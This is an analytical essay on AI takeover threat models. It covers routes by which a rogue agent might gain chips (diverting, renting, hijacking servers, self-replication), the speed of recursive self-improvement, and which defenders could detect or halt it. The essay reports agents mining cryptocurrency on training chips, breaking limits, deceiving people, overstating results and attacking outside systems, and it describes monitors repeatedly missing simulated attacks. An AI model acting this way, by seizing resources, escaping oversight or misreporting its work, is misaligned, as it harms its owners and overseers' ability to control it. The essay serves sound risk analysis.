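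People already run enormous numbers of AI copies for their own purposes, and a rogue system would control only some of them, so much depends on whose side the others would be on. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between different AIs doesn't help if they share goals that people don't and are willing to coordinate. If they aren't willing to coordinate, the copies working for banks, governments and cloud companies count against the rogue system, and its strength depends on its share of the world's chips. The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports him, since hundreds of agents joined together. But nearly all of them ran on OpenAI's models and were taking the same test, so the attack was weak evidence that rival companies' models would cooperate.

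The argument also applies much better to an AI developer than to the trading company, which never owned the chips that trained its agent. The trading company's agent has to get compute some other way.

### Ways to get chips

| Source | Cost | Delay | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own chips | Almost nothing | None | Engineers and network security staff |
| Rented chips | About $2.50 to $11 an hour each | Minutes to months | The cloud company, the bank and anyone who reads the bills |
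| Hijacked computers | Very little | About an hour per server in tests | The owners and security companies |
| A new data centre | Roughly $50 billion per gigawatt | Four months at the very best, usually years | Suppliers, power companies, officials and neighbours |

An agent also needs a model's file to run on the chips. Most companies that use a leading model send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the file. The trading company's agent could buy more of that service, but the extra copies would run on the developer's machines, and the developer could shut them down. To run copies elsewhere, the agent would have to steal the file or use an open model, which anybody can download. The best open models are weaker than the best closed ones.

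### Using the company's own chips

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported the first real case of an AI system diverting its owner's chips. The team was training an agent called ROME by letting it practise tasks with software tools and rewarding its successes. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), says that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alarms early one morning about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a digital currency's network.

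The team first suspected an ordinary intruder or a badly configured server. But the alarms kept returning at irregular times, and the team found from the training records that they coincided with the agent running code. The agent had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside the company. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither helped with its tasks.

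ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) dates the discovery to March 2026, but the team's paper appeared in December 2025.

This is good evidence that training can produce an agent that takes compute for a purpose nobody gave it. The evidence about why the agent did so is much weaker. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which fits the theory that resources help with almost any goal. But ROME may have been trying out commands it had seen in its training data. Mining was also a poor way to make money, since an AI chip normally earns far more when rented out. The paper doesn't report how much the agent mined or whether it tried to use the proceeds.

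The incident also shows that this route can be detected. Security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the network, although the training results had shown nothing wrong. A system that used spare chips only to think would send out less traffic, but the chips' owners would still have records of which programs ran on them. The number of copies a system could run depends on how much spare capacity there is. If a company owned 1,000 H100s and a system used 5% of them, it could run about 250 copies of itself. The trading company probably owns few AI chips or none.

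### Renting chips

Renting computers is the best option for a company's AI agent because the order looks ordinary. Trading firms rent computers to study markets, so a cloud company would have no reason to question a modest order from one. Karnofsky expected that human allies running copies of an AI might look like people renting servers for the same purpose.

Renting computing power is harder for an AI system without a company behind it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills involved, which include passing a bank's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud company. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at getting money and compute, and worse at installing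 a copy on the new machine and keeping it running.

These were simplified versions of the real tasks, and AISI thought that models were unlikely to complete the whole sequence outside a laboratory. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concluded that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The trading company's agent could skip those checks, because the company would already have an account.

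In 2024, METR analysed what a population of such agents might look like. It studied "rogue replication", in which agents get their own resources, copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. METR estimated that agents that captured 5% of the market for one common type of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2.50 an hour each, $300 million a year would rent about 13,700 H100 GPUs, enough for 68,000 copies of the one-terabyte model. An operation of that size would be a serious criminal organisation, though still a small part of the AI industry.

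The main obstacle in 2026 has been finding chips to rent. The research firm SemiAnalysis follows the chip industry and helps AI companies find capacity. In spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. Chips available without a long contract were sold out. Even 64 H100s or similar chips were hard to find, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some customers were paying $14 an hour for B200s that the cloud company could take back at short notice.

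A chip shortage limits the agent much as market impact limits a trader. The agent can outbid other customers for a few hundred chips, but a large order would push up the price and make providers curious about the buyer. Providers also prefer contracts of at least a year. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each would cost $24 million, more than twice the trading company's office budget, and the directors would probably have to sign for it.

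### Hijacking computers

An AI system that takes over other people's computers doesn't have to rent them or prove its identity. For a long time this was only a theoretical worry, because models couldn't copy themselves without help. In March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reported that nine AI systems had copied themselves unaided when researchers told them to. Those systems already had access to the machines they copied themselves to.

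In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit Palisade Research then tested whether models could break into a server with a planted weakness and install a working copy of an AI model there. Claude and GPT models can't access their own files, so they installed an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba instead.

| Model | Released | Success when it didn't refuse |
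|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all runs. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs and succeeded in 72%.

A small open model that runs on a single chip copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate trial, after one instruction from a person, it spread through three more machines on different continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If each copy made another at that pace, every 54 minutes, one copy could in theory become a thousand in nine hours.

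In the real world, that growth would stop early. The researchers chose easy targets with no defences and gave the model their addresses. A copy also needs a machine with powerful AI chips, and few internet-accessible servers have them. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers would probably be the main bottleneck. Owners of such servers pay a lot for them and are likely to notice when their own work slows down.

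Household devices are far more common and nobody watches them closely. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report experiments at Anthropic with small models on cheap devices such as television boxes. One model got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models still made mistakes when they had to complete all the steps in a row, but Zhou and Freeman expect that by about the end of 2026 they will match the models that can do so. Copies spread over many homes would be hard to shut down because they would have no centre.

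But a population of copies spreading from device to device would have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman expect it to double every few days. At one doubling every three days, growing from one device to a million would take two months. If a television box does a ten-thousandth of the work of an H100, a million boxes would do the work of 100 H100s, which the trading company could rent for $6,000 a day. The population might help a system survive, but it would add very little to what the system could do.

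Researchers disagree about how much these tests prove. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it examined pointed in opposite directions. It covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it misses the jump from 6% to 81%. It is still right that artificial tests may not predict what happens outside the test setting.

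Nearly all of these models were also following instructions. According to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no model try to copy itself unprompted in its tests, even as models got better at it. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat self-copying as an ability that requires extra safeguards on its own, a policy that made more sense when models were bad at it.

### Building data centres

To control hundreds of thousands of chips, an AI system would have to build data centres or get a company to build them. In 2025 an AI data centre cost roughly $50 billion per gigawatt of power, including chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A site of that size, a twentieth of a gigawatt, would therefore cost about $2.5 billion. A fund as profitable as Medallion could build two or three a year, but the trading company couldn't come close to affording one.

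The fastest large project so far was probably the first stage of Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024. xAI put 100,000 chips into an old factory in 122 days, with billions of dollars, a famous owner and direct help from Nvidia. It brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power. In 2025 an environmental group counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs of the site, more than twice as many as xAI had applied for permits to run. A site this large is very hard to hide, but its owner could still conceal what the chips are for, as the Omega Team did.

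### What limits the supply

Chip production expands slowly, even with extra money. An AI chip is a processor joined to several stacks of very fast memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the memory. Joining the parts, called packaging, takes special factories that have often been short of capacity. New factories for any of these steps usually take years to build, and their machines come from an even smaller group of suppliers.

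SemiAnalysis described shortages of TSMC's most advanced processors and several types of memory in early 2026. Contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data centre operators delayed or abandoned projects. For a while, the rush to buy compute reduced the amount available to rent.

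Electricity is the next limit. By SemiAnalysis's figures, each GB300 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the site's other power use, so 200,000 would need more than 400 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. In crowded areas, a new site may wait years for a grid connection. Generators are hard to get too, because AI companies have driven up the price of gas turbines.

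Only a few companies own chips on this scale. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have many of the largest clusters, and AI developers have reserved others on four- or five-year contracts. Renting 200,000 H100s for a year would cost about $4.4 billion. Executives and lawyers on both sides would have to negotiate an order that large, which couldn't be placed through a website, and they would want to know who was paying.

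These limits make it very unlikely that an AI starting with the trading company could quickly get hundreds of thousands of chips. They apply much less to a system inside a company that already has the chips. The number of copies can also grow without more chips, because better software can run more copies on the same hardware or get the same work out of a smaller model. Palisade's small open model needed only one chip to match GPT-5.4's success rate. If AI systems could make such improvements themselves, they could multiply without buying anything, so chip sellers would see no sign of it.

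## How quickly a takeover could unfold

The last of the six assumptions is that the system outpaces or survives the response. That depends on how fast the system improves, how fast it gathers money and machines, and how fast banks, companies and governments react. These speeds can be very different. A system might become much cleverer in a week while its new data centre waits two years for a power connection. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes better models from their effects on society, which also depend on people putting the models to use.

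A delay in discovering what an AI is doing can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how fast its abilities or resources grow. Suppose the trading company's directors take 55 days to discover what their agent is doing, the time OpenAI took to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack. If the agent's software doubles in efficiency every six months, it would become about 23% more efficient in that time. A business that doubles every 18 days, like the Omega Team's media company, would grow eightfold. Money that doubles every eight hours would double 165 times, reaching a sum far larger than any market could supply.

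### Three timetables

In most published takeover stories, the AI improves quickly. The stories differ more in how long it then needs to turn its intelligence into power.

| Story | How fast the AI improves | How fast it gains power | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega Team (2017) | Beats its makers at designing AI within five hours | Much better computer hardware within two years, political persuasion after that | Engineers have to learn to build its designs |
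| Clymer (2025) | Becomes superintelligent within the two years of the story | Secretly controls its developer's computers, then takes over | Its developer's supervision, until rivalry weakens it |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Goes from superhuman programmer to superintelligence in about nine months | Takes over about two and a half years later | It needs robots and factories that can replace people |

In the story that Nautilus reprinted, Prometheus is slightly worse at programming AI than its makers, the Omegas, at nine in the morning, but vastly faster. At two in the afternoon, its fifth version astonishes them. Progress after that first weekend takes much longer. The Omegas hire scientists and engineers at several sites and send them reports that Prometheus wrote, pretending that colleagues elsewhere did the research. Prometheus already knows the next steps, so the pace depends on how quickly people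 can understand and build things. Within a year of the launch, the Omegas also add free news channels, which first win viewers' trust. About two years after the launch, they start using the channels to change people's politics.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tells a story that stays closer to current AI development. In it, a company trains a powerful model called U3 through a loop of self-improvement. U3 automates the company's research while hiding its own aims. Employees worry that they can't understand its reasoning, but their managers press on because they are competing with other companies and countries. The short timetable therefore depends on the managers' decisions as well as the technology. If the company stopped for six months to investigate, events would take longer and might end differently.

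AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, gives the most detailed dates. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an AI that is better than any human programmer by March 2027, and a superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI waits until 2030 to kill nearly everyone, because until then it needs people to keep its machines running. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

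The authors have since changed their forecasts. Newspapers reported this as a delay to the end of the world, but the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors. Several of the authors had never considered 2027 the most likely date. Eli Lifland's middle estimate for a superhuman programmer, for example, had been 2030.

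In mid-2026 the group judged that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It now forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's simplest estimate assumes that AI already makes programmers twice as fast and would have to make them 20 times as fast to reach this point. The added speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until spring 2028. The group's fuller model now also includes the time needed to train each new AI system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

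### A model of self-improvement

All three timetables depend on AI speeding up AI research. Economists model this with an equation that Charles Jones developed in 1995 to study innovation in general. Let A be the level of the software, measured by how little compute it needs to reach a given ability, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1 because researchers get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

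Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling research effort then multiplies the speed of progress by 1.52 (2^0.6), while doubling the software level divides it by 1.32 (2^0.4). With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling of the software level would take 32% longer than the last.

If AI does the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then grows in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal and slows down if λ is smaller. If λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before (1/2^0.2). Measured in multiples of the first doubling time, the total is 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² and so on, which never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into less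 than four years.

An AI can't improve itself infinitely fast. Any useful calculation needs a minimum number of operations, signals take time to cross a chip, and a program that already uses half its hardware's capacity can at most double its speed. Training also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit, and that rising difficulty can end a period of acceleration.

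The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than 100 days, the length of the training run in the earlier example.

| Doublings | Improvement in software | Time in the bare equation | Time if a doubling takes at least 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 3.6 years | 6.0 years |
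| 40 | About 1 trillion times | 3.9 years | 11.5 years |

The limit prevents improvement from becoming infinite but barely delays the first thousandfold improvement, which might be enough for a takeover. The gap between λ and β affects the timing much more. A thousandfold improvement takes five years if the gap is zero and ten years if it is −0.2.

### What the estimates suggest

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made the best recent attempt to measure these numbers, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. When software progress is steady, the ratio λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The compute needed to train a model to a given ability has fallen by about two thirds each year, so software efficiency has about tripled each year. Research effort, measured by AI companies' staff and experimental chips, has grown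 at about the same rate. The ratio is therefore close to 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

The ratio could easily be higher or lower. Other estimates of software progress range from 1.5 times a year, for small models, to 10 times a year, for every kind of improvement combined. If research effort triples each year, these estimates give ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask how close the loop is to sustaining itself now, while people still do much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet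 that threshold.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of 9% per point, and the true gain is probably smaller because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The loop would then have a little over half the strength it needs.

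A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up software progress. In the same model, a loop with 56% of the required strength would more than double the long-run rate of progress, as long as the company kept adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% figure is rising, and they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

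Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), concluded that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They listed several things that might stop it but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That wouldn't guarantee a rapid acceleration, since each successor could be harder to build than the last.

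### Bottlenecks

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967, and it became known as Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 are thinking and 10 are waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times faster cuts the 90 weeks to 0.9, but the experiments still take 10. The project takes 10.9 weeks, so it goes about nine times faster. Even with instant thinking, it could go only ten times faster.

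A takeover that needs physical things would run into this repeatedly. The shares below are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

| Task | Normal time | Share that is thinking | Time with thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a trading program | 20 weeks | 99% | 3 days |
| Research that needs experiments | 100 weeks | 90% | 11 weeks |
| Agree a large contract | 10 weeks | 50% | 5 weeks |
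| Build a chip factory | 200 weeks | 20% | 160 weeks |

A plan that needs all four of these takes at least as long as building the factory. At the trading company, the agent could therefore become a brilliant trader within days but would still need years to make its own chips.

However, the law assumes that the plan stays the same. A cleverer system might find a plan that doesn't need the factory, such as renting chips that already exist. It might also learn as much from one experiment as people learn from five, or pay for several builders to work at once. Moderna settled on a design for its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. Faster thinking could have saved at most two days. But vaccines had usually taken many years, and money and urgency shortened the testing and manufacturing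 too.

AI research has its own bottleneck, because testing an idea takes chips. Suppose a company gets 100 times as many AI researchers but no more chips. If researchers can fully make up for missing chips and the two count equally, research effort rises about 50-fold. If they can only partly make up for them, it might rise 10-fold. If every idea needs the same amount of testing, it doesn't rise at all, because the extra researchers have to wait for chips.

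Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used ten years of data on four AI companies to study how easily researchers and chips can replace each other. One version of their model suggested that they can do so easily. Another, which allowed for experiments getting larger as the best models do, suggested that they can't. Ho and Whitfill have since argued that the debate rests on unreliable data and that only experiments are likely to settle it. For example, a company could give some teams more researchers and others more compute, and compare what they achieve.

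There is also evidence that many past software improvements worked well only in very large models. If so, better software needs more training compute to be useful, and a system with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use. But researchers may have found those improvements because they had more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

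### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most striking evidence of faster progress came in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, so a lower loss generally means a more capable model.

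Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because each reduction in loss normally takes far more compute than the one before.

AI's help with research may have caused the jump, but a simpler explanation could be that OpenAI was catching up, using ordinary human research and chips it already had. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the fast decline should end once the backlog is used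 up.

Broader measures of ability show no similar break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could hide the change. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and noted that pretraining loss does not measure the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. An AI system could become much more dangerous in that stage while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

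Tests of AI as a researcher provide more direct evidence, though their results conflict. Some measure research taste, the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. In preliminary results from the group P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Better judgement would ease the chip bottleneck, because a company that runs fewer useless experiments learns more from the same chips.

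*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another, harder test, in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both also overstated their results. Two newer models that already knew of the technique didn't fully match it either.

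This was a demanding comparison. People published the technique because it worked, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed to invent it too. But an intelligence explosion would need many such inventions, one after another.

These results suggest that AI is much better at choosing the next experiment in a well-defined task than at inventing a new method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to check from other research. In a July study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results.

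According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, although full self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable. By the company's own figures, its engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's *Notes* include an estimate by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code makes individual researchers only a little more than twice as productive.

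### The case for a slow takeover

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that one AI system is unlikely to leap ahead of everyone else. In his view, progress comes from many small improvements made by different organisations, which buy, copy and build on one another's work. A system that tried to improve alone would be competing with the research of the rest of the world. However, Hanson has suggested that machine intelligence could eventually make the world economy double every few months or even weeks, with the growth spread over many owners.

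Hanson's argument is a strong objection to a takeover by a single company's agent. The trading company's agent doesn't train models, so it gets smarter only when its developer releases a new version, which rivals can also buy. But the new version may arrive as a routine overnight update, and the agent's abilities could then jump while its passwords and spending limits stayed the same. The argument is also weaker for an AI developer that keeps its best model to itself, because rivals can't see the model to copy it.

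James Fodor, a critic of takeover stories, doubts that more intelligence would speed up science as much as those stories assume. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about 70 years, with no obvious matching acceleration in progress. AlphaZero, an often-cited example of fast learning, could master the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. A scientist can't learn chemistry that way. New technology also needs materials, precise manufacturing and long testing. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from early design to large-scale production.

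People who think a takeover could happen quickly reply that the number of papers is a poor measure of effort, and that costs in many industries do fall predictably as people put in more work. AIs doing research would also share ideas much faster than people do, so even a gradual build-up of knowledge would take less time. And an AI seeking power could start with existing machines, money and staff, as with the trading company, so it wouldn't have to invent a fighter jet.

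In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Hospitals, courts and banks have to rewrite rules, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a cleverer model doesn't do this for them. Local politics can also slow the growth of compute. Residents' opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

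Clark has also conceded in his newsletter, Import AI, that Amdahl's law may limit how much AI speeds up research, and that there is little evidence of AI having the rare insights that change a field. But he thinks better engineering alone would produce companies that move faster and need fewer people.

Slow adoption protects people only while it keeps AI away from important systems. If most banks and power companies let AI do little, a rogue system has less to seize. But a takeover could begin at the company that gives AI the most control, even if most companies are more cautious. Organisations that take years to adopt AI may also be just as slow to respond to an attack by it. A system that needs three years to build up its power would still succeed if governments needed five to agree on what to do.

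## What could detect and stop it

If the trading company's agent misuses its access, the company's staff have the first chance to notice. The company's bank, cloud provider and broker come next, then the police and the courts, and usually governments last. Those who find out later can stop more, but they need more people to agree before they act.

| Defender | What they can see | Time to act | What they can halt | What a system with copies elsewhere keeps |
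|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | Logins, network traffic, programs running | Minutes, once they decide | Credentials and machines inside the company | Outside copies and money already moved |
| Auditors | Accounts, contracts, bank balances | Usually once a year | Nothing directly | Nearly everything |
| Bank | Payments and payees | Seconds to days | The company's accounts | Accounts at other banks, cryptocurrency |
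| Cloud provider | Bills, traffic, chip use | Minutes, once it decides | Rented machines | Copies at other providers |
| Broker and exchange | Orders and positions | Under a second to minutes | Trading | Everything except the ability to trade there |
| Police and courts | What others report | Days to years | Accounts, machines and people within their reach | Whatever is abroad |
| Governments | Reports from all the others | Days to years | Models, data centres, chip sales | Copies in countries that don't cooperate |

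### Inside the company

A security team can cancel an agent's credentials in minutes, but it may not discover for months that it needs to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August because the first search had missed some transcripts.

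Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious. This is some evidence that such incidents were rare, though it depends on one Claude model judging the work of others. If an AI developer took seven months to find a break-in by its own model, an ordinary trading firm could easily take longer.

OpenAI has tried to shorten the delay since its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because staff have to pause the activity when they are unsure, but it takes more staff time as the number of agents grows. If each agent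 sets off one false alarm every 1,000 days, a firm with 100 agents has one every ten days. A firm with 100,000 agents has 100 a day, which take 50 hours to check at half an hour each. Staff with that many alarms will be tempted to dismiss them quickly.

Monitoring can also miss the same attack repeatedly. For its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. If each check had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, ten checks would miss only about one attack in a thousand. They missed half, so repeating the same check adds much less protection than its average catch rate suggests. A different kind of check would help more, such as a person comparing the cloud bill with the list of machines the company thinks it rents.

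Auditors do make comparisons of that kind, and they can check directly with the bank and the suppliers. But a yearly audit may begin months after the event, and auditors can't freeze a bank account. They can refuse to sign off on the company's financial statements, which may lead lenders and customers to leave.

### Banks, cloud companies and brokers

The trading company's bank can freeze its accounts the same day. If the bank is only suspicious, US rules generally give it 30 days to file a report with the Treasury and forbid it from telling the customer about the report. So the bank could suspect the agent's payments for weeks without telling the directors.

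A cloud provider can see how many machines a customer rents, how heavily it uses them and where their traffic goes, but it usually doesn't check what the customer's programs are for. It can suspend the account within minutes, and the model's developer can refuse the company's requests. Neither step would stop an open model running on machines rented elsewhere. The software company MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can stop one agent or all of a company's agents and block their credentials, but only if those agents depend on the systems it controls.

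AI chips could be designed to run only with a valid licence, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024. If the licence lapsed, any copies of the AI on those chips would stop, wherever they were. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to use it. Chips already sold without the technology would keep running.

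Brokers and exchanges can respond fastest because their computers can automatically reject an order or halt trading. But a halt leaves the agent with the money it has already made.

Each of these firms sees a piece of the company's business that could look normal. The broker sees profitable trades, the bank sees a customer paying its cloud bill, and the cloud provider sees a customer who pays on time. Somebody would have to compare the three records to notice that trading profits were paying for machines the traders never use. The directors and auditors are entitled to see all three, so the outside firms can't fully replace attentive people inside the company.

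### Police, courts and governments

A court can freeze a company's assets within a day or so if someone makes an urgent application. The order binds the company, its directors and its banks, because the AI is not a legal person. Police can seize machines in their own country, but requests for evidence or machines abroad often take months.

The closest precedent for stopping copies on hijacked computers is the police work against botnets, networks of infected machines that criminals control. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, which had infected more than 1.6 million computers. They removed the software from the infected machines in April, but criminals had rebuilt the network by November. Countries can act together against software spread around the world, but this operation took about two years to plan, and Emotet could not plan its own return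 the way a superintelligent AI might.

Whether such a clean-up succeeds depends on whether defenders can remove copies faster than new ones are made. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days, which is growth of about 26% a day. Defenders then have to remove at least 21% of them each day to keep the number level. Clearing a million copies takes about 110 days if defenders remove 30% a day, and 30 days if they remove 50%. A small increase in the removal rate therefore makes a large difference when the rate is near 21%, and so does starting early.

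Governments may first have to work out what they are dealing with. RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, ran an exercise in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes working out who was responsible as a central need, because the answer determines how to treat other countries. A country that blames a rival's army for an AI's attack could start a war and lose the rival's help. In the game, RAND told the players after about a week that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. The designers chose this and were not making a forecast, but if an AI's copies doubled every three days, their number would grow fivefold in a week.

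### What METR found inside the AI companies

Agents inside an AI company have advantages that the trading company's agent lacks, including plenty of chips and many other agents around them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models.

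METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They could do engineering work that takes experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves.

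On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or broke the limits set for them in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of bad behaviour, though its quality varied. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring found several weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR still judged that models of that time would have great difficulty evading that monitoring.

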